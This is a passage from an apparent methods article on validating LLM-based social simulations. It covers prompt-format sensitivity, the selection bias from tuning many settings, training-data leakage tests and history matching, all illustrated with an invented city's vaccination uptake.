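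The third outcome was the correlation between the two questionnaires, which was 0.26 among the people. The configurations' estimates ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with full demographic information and one question at a time. Changing only the temperature lowered the estimate to 0.00 at 0.5 and to −0.18 at 1.5. Random variation between calls is unlikely to explain the spread, because the 31 usable configurations with temperature zero, where a model's replies vary least, covered the same full range.

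No configuration did well on all three outcomes, because none ranked people well. Configurations that did better on one outcome had little tendency to do better on the others. Those that ranked people better on the first questionnaire were slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. A team that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore select quite different configurations as the best, depending on the rule.

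Two small questionnaires and 85 people are limited evidence, so Cummins also re-examined a well-known success. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict each respondent's answer to one question in a US election survey from that person's other answers. The associations between questions in the simulated data correlated at 0.72 with those in the real data. Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 respondents and 66 configurations, of which 53 produced enough usable answers. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

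The highest score, 0.84, came from a configuration that gave complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 respondents. Among configurations that gave complete answers for at least 100, the highest score was 0.78. The top-scoring configuration again used GPT-3.5, this time at a temperature of 1.5 with full information, a combination that had done worse than most at recovering the correlation in the first study. Copying the settings that worked in someone else's study is therefore a poor way to choose one's own. Cummins also found no sign that newer models did better than older ones.

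### The same persona as a paragraph, a list and a table

Cummins's respondents answered separately, and he warns against assuming that his results apply to simulations in which agents interact. Ye and colleagues tested interacting agents, first in the paper that reported the 76-point swing in cooperation and then more fully. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

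Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stays competitive. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. In the fuller study, the difference was 75.2 points. The table below shows the change in cooperation in percentage points. Its last two columns show the largest difference between any two versions of the game's instructions or of the record of past rounds.

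| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | Game instructions | Record of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The list makes "stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, so its text differs slightly from the paragraph's. Those words alone don't seem to explain the difference in cooperation, because the table also contains them and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with the paragraph. Nobody could have guessed this pattern from reading the prompts, and a team that had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format hardly matters.

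Testing agents one at a time would not have resolved the problem either, because interaction can magnify or hide the effect of a change in format. Against four simple computer opponents, such as one that always cooperates, switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, about a third of the effect when two agents played each other. Switching from paragraph to table changed cooperation by 59 points against the simple opponents but by only one point between two agents.

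Ye and colleagues' second simulation is closer to the city's. A hundred agents with fixed views on regulating AI spent 15 rounds on a social network, where they could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers measured how much agents kept to others who shared their view, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means random mixing. With GPT-5.2, writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points lowered this figure by 0.194. The agents chose the same kind of action in both versions 99.7% of the time, but addressed the same person in only 55% of decisions. A check of action types alone would have found almost no difference between the versions.

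The two papers disagree about which other choices matter in this network. In the earlier one, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the clustering by 0.030, and changing how often agents became active had no clear effect. In the later one, the number of posts changed the clustering by 0.001, and the activity rate changed it by 0.068. The later study deserves more weight because it compares matched runs and corrects for the number of tests. Still, because the same team found different sensitive choices in the two studies, other teams should not rely on the literature for a list of "safe" choices.

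Some sensitivity is appropriate. When Ye and colleagues started with a network in which like-minded agents were more often connected, the final clustering rose from 0.142 to 0.287. Real societies differ in how often like-minded people are connected, so this difference should affect a simulation's results. Writing the agents' descriptions as bullet points corresponds to no difference between real societies, so it should not affect them.

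Other studies have found that wording has fairly little effect. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reworded an instruction telling the model to answer consistently and saw little change, although asking for inconsistent answers pushed agreement with people below chance. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), fuller profiles improved accuracy with diminishing returns and larger models did better, and these main findings held across three prompts and two temperatures. Both studies gave the model a good deal of information about each person's attitudes or earlier answers, which probably reduced the effect of wording. The second study's findings are also comparisons, which can hold even when a change of prompt shifts every score. The city's team can hope that wording has similarly little effect in its own simulation, but it has to check.

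### How much the best of 200 settings flatters itself

Suppose the city's team tries 200 settings that are equally good, each missing the city's real uptake by an average of 7 percentage points over a long period (all figures here are invented). The team can measure the error over only twelve months, so luck makes some settings look better than others. Assume this noise is independent across settings and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

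The largest of 200 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.75 on average. The best-looking setting will therefore appear about 2.75 × 2 = 5.5 points better than it is, with a measured error of 1.5 points instead of 7. The chance that at least one of the 200 settings has a measured error below the team's stated tolerance of two points is about 71%, even though the true error of every setting is 7 points.

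Even a small search creates a false advantage, about 3.1 points with ten settings. The advantage grows slowly with the number of settings, reaching about 6.5 points with a thousand.

Searching can still find a better setting. If the settings' true errors also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will really be about 1.2 points better than average, but it will look about 6.1 points better.

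Real settings are rarely independent, because they share a language model, most of their prompts and the same twelve figures. If a mobile clinic raised uptake in month eight, every setting that lacks the clinic will miss that month's figure. Only noise that differs between settings can produce a false winner. When the noise in every pair of settings has correlation ρ, the false advantage becomes 5.5 × √(1 − ρ), which is 3.9 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.7 points at ρ = 0.9. The shared noise can still make all 200 settings look better or worse on these twelve months than they would on the next twelve.

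Cummins randomly split the 85 people into two halves, picked the configuration that came closest to the correlation between questionnaires in one half, and tested it on the other. Its error rose from 0.003 in the first half to 0.38 in the second. In the election survey, with 500 people, the best configuration's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. He also split the 85 people 1,000 times and tested whether a silicon sample could predict one half's correlation better than the other half of the people could. On average, fewer than half of the configurations did, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits, so a researcher free to choose a configuration afterwards could almost always have reported that silicon samples predicted better than people.

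### Remedies, and their price with twelve data points

The least demanding remedy is to freeze the settings, which uses up no data. On a fixed date, the team stores the exact version of the language model, every prompt, the code and the scoring rule, and changes nothing afterwards. The team then has to leave in any mistakes noticed later, because correcting them after seeing the test results turns the test data into tuning data.

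Manning and Horton built their agents and fixed the settings months before creating a family of 883,320 new games. They drew 1,500 of the games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the same language model did without the agents' instructions. The agents also predicted people's choices better than two standard theories of how people play. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole family, but not to vaccination or anything else outside it.

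Next, the team should hold back the last months of data, say nine to twelve, rather than months chosen at random. Random months would be a weak test because uptake is cumulative, so the figure for month six must lie between those for months five and seven, and any smooth curve will pass close to it. Holding back four months does make the test much noisier. If the noise comes from the months themselves and they are independent, an average over four months is √3 times as noisy as one over twelve, so the standard deviation rises from 2 points to about 3.5. Tuning on only eight months also raises the best-looking setting's false advantage from 5.5 points to 6.7. Even so, a setting with a true error of 7 points would now pass the two-point test only about 7% of the time, against the 71% chance of finding a passing one among 200, though a good setting could easily fail as well.

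Splitting by place may be better, because the team can still tune on every month of data. If the register records uptake in 20 neighbourhoods, the team can tune on 14 and test on six. The six are not fully independent tests, because residents of all 20 saw the same news that year. A split by question means tuning on uptake and testing on something else, such as the reasons unvaccinated residents give for waiting. This requires a survey, unless one already exists. Passing such a test would be impressive, because success on one of Cummins's outcomes did little to predict success on another.

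Held-out data also become less useful as a test when they are reused. If the team checks the simulation against months nine to twelve, rewrites a prompt and checks again, it has begun to tune on those months. After ten rounds, they are no better as a test than the first eight months.

Logging every configuration tried takes almost no effort, since the program can do it automatically. The log should include early runs that nobody thought of as experiments. It does not remove the selection effect, but readers can use it to estimate how large the effect is. With only a dozen figures to fit, readers mostly need to know whether the fit took three attempts or 200.

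Preregistration adds a public, dated commitment. Cummins recommends that researchers state the intended use, the human data for comparison and the measure of success before generating anything. Ye and colleagues would add the alternative settings, the number of runs and how much change would still be consistent with the claim. This commitment is weak when the data already exist, because a researcher can run the simulation privately, reword the prompt until the result looks right, and then register the version that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration cannot prevent this. The alternative given in its title is to register the analysis for a later language model. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because a prompt can behave very differently in another model, as the Prisoner's Dilemma showed. The city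 could more simply register the frozen setting now and test it against months 13, 14 and 15, which nobody can have tuned to, though this means waiting three months for only three figures.

Finally, the team can report the results of all reasonable settings instead of one. Cummins uses a specification curve, a chart that orders every result from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each. A reader then sees the median of 0.58 as well as the 0.84. The team has to decide what counts as reasonable before seeing the scores. It should also separate choices that represent real differences between societies from choices of format, as Ye and colleagues do in their TRAILS audit scheme. This remedy uses up no data, but the computing can be expensive. *Predicting Effects* needed more than four million calls to a language model to run 144 combinations on nine experiments. At the prices Larooij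 and Törnberg give for a modest simulation, 200 settings with ten runs each would cost $10,000 with the cheaper model and $200,000 with the stronger one.

With so few figures, many settings will fit about equally well, even after a systematic search has ruled out the bad ones. Suppose 60 of the city's 200 settings do, and their predictions for the effect of publishing neighbourhood figures range from a one-point drop in uptake to a six-point gain. The officials wanted to know whether the gain would reach three points. They should see the whole range, because the twelve figures give the team no good reason to prefer one of the 60 settings to another.

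## Checking whether the language model already knows the outcome

Suppose the invented city's team tuned nothing. It wrote one set of prompts, ran the simulation once, and got a curve within a point of all twelve monthly figures. The simulation could still be overfitted, because training had already adjusted the language model's parameters to predict a huge body of text. If that text includes the city's vaccination reports, the team is testing the simulation on data that helped to build it. Holding back months nine to twelve from tuning doesn't solve this, because the developer may already have trained the model on them.

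Leakage, meaning information about the outcome in the model's training data, takes two forms. The model may have learned the outcome itself, for example from a news report that 62% of adults had been vaccinated by the end of the year. Or it may have learned from later evidence about the outcome, such as residents' posts about queues or an article on why the autumn campaign worked, which don't give the figure but together can push the agents towards it. This second form is harder to detect because the model has no figure to reproduce.

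Leakage can also affect tasks that don't look like prediction. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the financial crisis might classify the article as optimistic, while one trained on later text might classify it as negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Such knowledge would very probably change a simulated resident's decision about whether to trust a new vaccine.

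### What models recall, and whether they can ignore it

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for US economic statistics by name and date. For dates before the cutoff, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 points for quarterly GDP growth. For dates after the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 points for unemployment and 0.95 points for GDP growth.

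They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have dropped sharply after 2010, since nobody forecasts the economy that well. After the model's real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. An earlier version of the paper by Lopez-Lira and colleagues notes that the 40% figure rests on five quarters, so it means little by itself, but the other statistics show the same sharp drop.

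These results date from 2025 and come from a model that is now old. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with nine models and more than 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. Models scored much better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. A vaccination campaign that made national news is probably closer to the politics and geopolitics questions.

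Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Under the instruction, about 98% of the written explanations did not mention later events, but the scores still showed the advantage. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often but had larger gaps. The city's team therefore cannot rule out the problem in its simulation by reading the agents' explanations for getting vaccinated.

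In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test for leakage by changing only the date in a prompt. They give a model some economic statistics, tell it to use no other knowledge from after a certain year, and ask for an interest-rate forecast. They then repeat the prompt with the same statistics but say the current date is far in the future. A model that follows the instruction should give the same spread of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. The city's team could easily run the same check by moving the simulation to 2045 and keeping every other input the same. If the curve changes, the model is using information from the calendar year that the team did not put in. An unchanged curve would not rule out leakage, because the model may recognise the episode from other details.

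In June 2025, Lopez-Lira and colleagues called it unclear whether any of this mattered for simulated survey answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*. They had personas rate obscure real things, such as psyllium husk, and invented twins with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". The prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. In 96 questions put to each of two models, no persona claimed to recognise a real item. But across five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, personas rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale, and household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points lower.

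The differences are modest, and the sound of the names may explain some of them, since nobody ran the same test on people who truly had not heard of the items. Still, asking a persona what it knows is not a sufficient check. A simulated resident may act on the vaccine's later safety record even if the prompt describes someone who never follows the news.

### Why a drop in accuracy at the cutoff proves little

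The obvious test for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. Li and colleagues improved on this by comparing two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data cover roughly that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data end in September 2024. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions about events after both models' cutoffs, so the difference does not come from general ability. But DeepSeek-V3.2 may have done better either because it had seen the answers or because it had more background on late 2024.

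Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this ambiguity is unavoidable. Backtesting means asking a model to predict past events as though they had not happened yet. The model's score combines skill, leakage and what they call recency, which is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close an event is to the model's cutoff. A model has more relevant background for an event one month after its cutoff than for one a year after, so accuracy falls as events get further past the cutoff, even without leakage.

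To show this, they scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could be in the training data. They then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of contamination.

The general result is a theorem about what scores can reveal. A model gives a probability P for an event, and the outcome Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Its error is (P − Y)². Let g be the time from the training cutoff to the date the outcome became known, so that g is negative for outcomes the model might have seen. Let x be the question's difficulty, for which the forecasts of a human crowd can serve as a measure. The average error that the researcher observes is then

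m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g),

where m₀ is the honest error, the one the model would have made using legitimate information only, and L is the reduction due to leakage. Zhang and Stadie assume only that L is zero after the cutoff and never negative before it. They want to know the inflation, which is the average amount by which leakage flatters the model on questions from before the cutoff:

B = E[m₀ − m | g < 0].

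By the theorem, the scores are compatible with every value of B from 0 to E[1 − m | g < 0]. Before the cutoff, the researcher sees only the difference between the honest error m₀ and the leakage L, so any honest error between m and 1 can be paired with a leakage that produces the same scores. If the average error before the cutoff is 0.10, the average honest error could be 0.10, with no leakage, or anything up to 1. Values near 1 are implausible, because answering 50% to every question gives an error of 0.25. But capping the honest error at 0.25 still leaves B anywhere between 0 and 0.15. Asking more questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.10 but wouldn't narrow that range.

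Similar scores on older and newer questions don't rule out leakage either. If the older questions were harder to answer without already knowing the outcomes, leakage could raise the model's scores on them to the level of the newer ones.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Measurement needs some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie offer two estimators, each with its own assumption about the honest error.

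One check uses the model's known training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes, or leakage, stops at the cutoff. If error without leakage would change smoothly across the cutoff, any sudden rise in observed error there equals the amount by which leakage had lowered it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, so a small jump does not rule out a larger effect on earlier outcomes. The jump is blurred because developers' published cutoffs are approximate, text about an event may take months to enter the training data, and some outcomes are nearly certain before they are official.

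The other estimator compares the suspect model with a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. In an invented example, the suspect model's error rises by 0.08 from the earlier questions to the later ones and the control's rises by 0.05, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.03. This is valid only if both models' errors would have changed by the same amount without leakage. A control too weak to benefit from recent background information makes the suspect model appear to have seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they used a well-matched control, but their estimate for it rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

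They also tested the estimators on planted leakage. They further trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same documents about 988 questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. On questions with no such documents, the two copies did equally well. On questions with one document, the informed copy's squared error was about 0.01 lower, and on those with 64 it was 0.063 lower. The estimators found the leakage at the right date, but the jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy also learned to lean towards "no", which made it less accurate on later questions and made the jump larger. A jump is therefore good evidence that leakage exists but a poor estimate of its size.

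They found clear leakage in one commercial model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time was 0.078 larger on questions from the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions from the 90 days after. However, only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Five models looked contaminated in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the adjusted estimates showed no significant leakage, although the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. These results are less alarming than those for GPT-4o, which makes sense because many web pages repeat the US unemployment rate, while a typical forecasting question gets far less coverage.

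### How a partial memory flatters a forecast

Leakage need not be complete to do damage. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the true outcome,

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y,

where w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model has the answer). The blend shrinks the distance from the truth by a factor of 1 − w, so it shrinks the squared error by (1 − w)². The part of the error that disappears is

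inflation = honest squared error × w(2 − w).

In the invented city, uptake did pass 60%. Suppose a forecast made without knowing the outcome would have given this event a probability of 0.6. If w, the weight on the remembered outcome, is 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.8, halfway between 0.6 and 1. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. Even w = 0.3 removes about half the error.

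The inflation also grows with the honest error. If the honest forecast had been only 0.2, the same w would have reduced the squared error from 0.64 to 0.16, a gain four times as large. Leakage therefore inflates the score most when a simulation reproduces a turn that surprised everyone, which is the kind of match a team will be proudest of. In the planted test, the formula worked fairly well overall, but it overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had seen.

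### What carries over to many agents

Zhang and Stadie proved their theorem for forecasting questions that one model answers by a fixed procedure. The argument also covers a simulation with frozen settings, averaged over enough runs, because it doesn't depend on how the forecaster works. It requires only dated outcomes and an error with an upper limit, and an uptake figure cannot be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. So we cannot tell from the city's match alone how much of it is due to leakage, and adding more months or more cities of the same kind would not help.

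Measuring the leakage is harder than for forecasts because both estimators need many outcomes on each side of the cutoff, and the city has twelve in all. Uptake is also cumulative, so a model that has memorized the 58% figure for the last month before its cutoff will be close in the next month too, and there may be hardly any jump to find. A team with data from many cities would do better to use new vaccinations per month.

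The blending formula may not apply here at all, although its algebra works for percentages as well as probabilities. If a simulation without leakage would end at 54% and the truth is 62%, w = 0.75 brings the result to 60%, just inside the team's two-point tolerance. But the agents aren't asked to forecast the city's total. Each one decides whether a particular person gets vaccinated, and knowing that the city reached 62% doesn't settle that. Leakage can affect the total only through those decisions, perhaps by making every agent a little more willing. When agents copy one another, a small increase in willingness can spread through the population or die out, and no fixed w describes both outcomes.

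Information in the model may also not affect the result. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines why models that understand a social situation still fail to reproduce what human groups do in it. One reason is that a model can describe how often people choose something without choosing it that often itself. In the paper's example, people cooperate a quarter of the time under one condition and three quarters of the time under another, while the model, trained to be agreeable, always cooperates. So even if a model can recite the city's figures, the team still has to check whether they affected the curve.

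Researchers have disagreed about whether training data explains the outcome of a simulation in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word. Each agent meets a series of partners and sees only its own past rounds, and the population eventually settles on one word. Social scientists had already studied this "naming game" for years. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the rules to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing a published result. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words with odd symbols probably wouldn't help, because the structure of the game remains recognisable.

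The simulation's designers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), disagree in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointing out that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model used its known result. When they asked the models, every one assumed it was facing a single opponent, not a population. A pair that stuck to its first successful word would have blocked agreement across the whole group. Some populations abandoned an established word for another without outside influence, and which word won depended on the model.

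The reply is convincing about the details, since the agents could not have learned from any publication which word would win. It is a weaker defense of the simulation as evidence about people. The designers also report that a small committed minority can overturn a convention, as in human experiments, but those experiments were published in 2018 and could be in the training data too.

### Checks for the city's simulation, and what each can miss

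The quickest check is to ask the language model directly for the city's monthly uptake, as in the earlier baseline. A correct answer proves that the model has the figures, but a wrong one proves little, because another prompt might bring them out and because the question cannot detect evidence the model has absorbed.

The best test uses events after the training cutoff. Experiments offer a similar test if their results appeared after the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend counting from the model's release date, because stated cutoffs are often vague. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further by collecting forecasts of US economic indicators before the official figures come out. The city's plan to freeze the simulation and predict months 13 to 15 does the same, if those months have not happened yet. But with only three figures, the simulation could pass or fail by luck.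 Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a handful of later results as a "robustness check" on a large set of earlier ones, because such a small sample would not reveal even serious memorisation.

A failure after the cutoff is also ambiguous, because the agents may have the wrong mechanism or the model may simply lack recent news that every resident knows, such as a scandal at the health department. Supplying news in the prompts helps, but letting agents search the web can bring leakage back. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave three models a search tool restricted to pages from before a set date and asked about events that none of the models could have memorised. Between 17% and 19% of the reasoning that drove the predictions still relied on later facts, because pages carry wrong dates or get edited after publication. The team should instead give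 agents a fixed archive of news that someone has checked.

A team can avoid the wait by testing against unpublished data. If the register holds uptake by neighbourhood and the city has never released it, those figures cannot have been in the model's training data. The training data may still have covered which districts had long queues, or their incomes and politics, so this test rules out recall of the figures but not the use of related evidence. It also works only while the data stay private. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that OpenAI may train later models on what ordinary ChatGPT users type unless they opt out, so a team that pastes its held-out figures into a chatbot could spoil its own test. Running a downloadable model on the team's own computers prevents this.

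Another approach is to use a language model whose training data stop before the period in question. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They filtered web pages by the date a crawler had collected them, which guarantees that no later pages get in. They also built new instruction-following examples, because examples from a modern chatbot could have carried later knowledge. Each example could use only words from a document of the right year, plus common connecting words.

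Researchers can use such a series to estimate leakage by switching models. Yan and colleagues had the models label about 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When they gave each headline to a model from before its year, a label one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When they gave every headline to the newest model, whose training data covered the later years, the figure was 0.330. The effect differs by task, and He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found only modest bias in a similar application with their own dated models. The city's team could run its simulation on one model from before the campaign and one from after it. Part of any difference would be due to recency, however, because the older model also lacks legitimate knowledge of the months just before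 the campaign.

The main drawback is quality. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and satisfied only about 35% of prompts on a standard test of following checkable instructions. This makes them a weak basis for simulating 10,000 distinct residents. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on what remains once leakage is gone. It would be impressive if a dated model reproduced the city's curve, but a failure may be due to the model's size. A pass also doesn't transfer to a newer language model, because that would be a different setting.

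A few developers publish their training data, so a team can search it for the city's figures. Finding them settles the question, but a search can fail even when the data reveal the outcome. A study of *soft contamination* searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of programming test questions. It found them for 76% of the questions in one test and all of those in another. The usual filters would miss these versions because they look for matching strings of words. Similarly, a search for "62%" would miss "more than six in ten adults", and no search for the figure would find the article about the autumn campaign.

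The model may recognise the city even after its name is replaced with an invented one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a company's earnings call with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. From remarks about wholesale backlogs and design centres, it correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The team can test the disguise by asking the model to guess the city, but a model that guesses wrong might still recognise the country and the year. Renaming also removes legitimate local knowledge, so a worse match afterwards may not mean that leakage caused the original match.

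Altering the history tests more directly whether the agents respond to their circumstances. Suppose uptake in the real city jumped in month eight because a mobile clinic arrived. The team removes the clinic from everything the agents read and runs the simulation again. If uptake still jumps in month eight, something other than the clinic caused it, most likely the model's memory of the real outcome. If the jump disappears, the agents are reacting to the clinic, but the size of their reaction could still come from memory, and the team has no record of the city without the clinic to compare it with.

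## Ruling out settings with history matching

Suppose the invented city's team has found no sign of leakage. It still has 60 settings that fit the twelve monthly figures about equally well but predict different effects from publishing neighbourhood figures. Most calibration methods would pick the setting with the smallest error. History matching instead discards the settings that are very unlikely to have produced the recorded data and keeps the rest. Engineers used it on models of oil reservoirs in the 1990s, and scientists have since applied it to models of galaxy formation, the climate and the spread of HIV.

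### When a miss is too large

A setting that misses the observed figure may still be a good one. The figure itself may be slightly wrong, and no simulation matches reality exactly even at its best setting (the model discrepancy). There is also a third source of error, because the team can't run every setting and has to rely on an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. Implausibility compares the miss with all three:

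I(x) = |z − E[f(x)]| / √(V_emulator + V_observation + V_discrepancy)

Here x is the setting, z is the observed figure, E[f(x)] is the emulator's prediction of the simulation's output, and each V is a variance, the square of a standard deviation.

In the invented city, the register shows 62% vaccinated, and the emulator predicts 55% for one particular setting. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for the emulator, 1.5 for the observation and 2 for the discrepancy. The variances add up to 1 + 2.25 + 4 = 7.25, and the square root is 2.69. The implausibility is the 7-point gap divided by this, 7 / 2.69 = 2.6, which is below the usual cutoff of 3, so the setting stays. If the team had assumed no discrepancy, the implausibility would have been 7 / √3.25 = 3.9, and the setting would have been ruled out. The result therefore depends on the standard deviation chosen for the discrepancy, which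 the team can't get directly from the data.

The cutoff of 3 comes from a rule that the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim discussed in 1994. For any continuous distribution with a single peak, at most 4/(9k²) of the probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean. With k = 3 that is 4.9%. If the setting were right and the three standard deviations were realistic, a miss this large would happen less than one time in twenty, whatever the exact shape of the errors. (For a normal distribution it would happen about 0.3% of the time.)

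The team calculates an implausibility for each of the twelve monthly figures and usually judges the setting by the largest. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to simulated particle collisions, also describes using the second- or third-largest. That would prevent a single odd month, such as the one when the mobile clinic arrived, from ruling out every setting without a clinic. For this to work, the team would have to use new vaccinations per month, because a jump in cumulative uptake affects every later figure too.

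The settings that survive form the set "not ruled out yet". The name is deliberately cautious, since a setting can survive only because little is known about it. Suppose the emulator predicts 50% for another setting, but with a standard deviation of 6 points because the team has run nothing similar. The implausibility is 12 / 6.5 = 1.8, so the setting survives. This is lower than the implausibility of the setting at 55%, even though its predicted match is worse.

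### Emulators and waves

Iskauskas and colleagues' simulator shows why an emulator is necessary. One version has 19 adjustable parameters, and trying every combination of just their highest and lowest values would take 2¹⁹ runs, more than half a million. An emulator can typically make a prediction in about a ten-millionth of a second.

History matching goes through these steps:

1. Choose a range for each parameter and spread a few dozen settings across the ranges. A common design, the Latin hypercube, divides each range into equal intervals and uses each interval once.
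2. Run the simulation several times at each setting, since a simulation with random elements gives a different result each time.
3. Fit an emulator to the results.
4. Use it to calculate the implausibility of a very large number of settings, and discard those above the cutoff.
5. Choose new settings from those that remain, run the simulation on them, fit a better emulator and repeat. Each repetition is a wave.

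*Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (Kimpton, Challenor and Salter, 2024) is a tutorial with public code that works through three waves of history matching on a small model of wolves and sheep. It starts with 30 settings and ten runs of each.

The usual emulator is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose the team's initial guess for every setting is 50% uptake with a standard deviation of 4 points, and testing one setting then gives 58%. If the output of an untested setting has correlation c with that of the tested one, the new prediction is 50 + 8c and its standard deviation is 4√(1 − c²). For a close neighbour with c = 0.8, this gives 56.4% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For a distant setting with c = 0.2, it gives 51.6% and 3.9 points, close to the initial guess. Real emulators combine many runs and allow for noise,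 but the principle is the same.

Later waves can rule out settings that earlier ones could not, because the emulator becomes more accurate as the region shrinks. A setting with a prediction of 54% has an implausibility of 8 / 2.69 = 2.97, just under the cutoff. If further runs confirm the prediction and make the emulator's uncertainty negligible, the denominator falls to 2.5, the implausibility rises to 3.2, and the team can rule the setting out. The setting at 55% would reach only 2.8 even if more runs confirmed its prediction, so it would remain. The team can stop once the emulator's uncertainty is small compared with the other two uncertainties.

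A poor emulator can rule out good settings, which are then excluded from later waves. Iskauskas and colleagues therefore ran the simulator at 800 settings in each wave but trained the emulators on only 300 or 350. They used the rest to check the emulators' predictions, and in particular to check that no setting with acceptable simulator output had been ruled out.

### Why keep a whole set

The setting that fits best out of many often does so by luck, as the invented search through 200 settings showed. History matching doesn't favor the closest fit, so a lucky setting stays in the set alongside the others. It also keeps settings from different regions of the parameter space, whereas a search for the minimum error may settle in one region and miss the others.

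This matters most when the question is about something other than the data used for fitting. Holden, Edwards and colleagues (2015) point out in *ABC for climate* that climate scientists want to know what the acceptable settings imply about the future climate. The city's team can likewise simulate publication with every remaining setting and give the officials the range of effects.

However, the range is not a probability distribution. If 45 of the 60 settings predict a gain of at least three points, that does not make such a gain 75% likely, because the proportion depends on how the team spread its settings.

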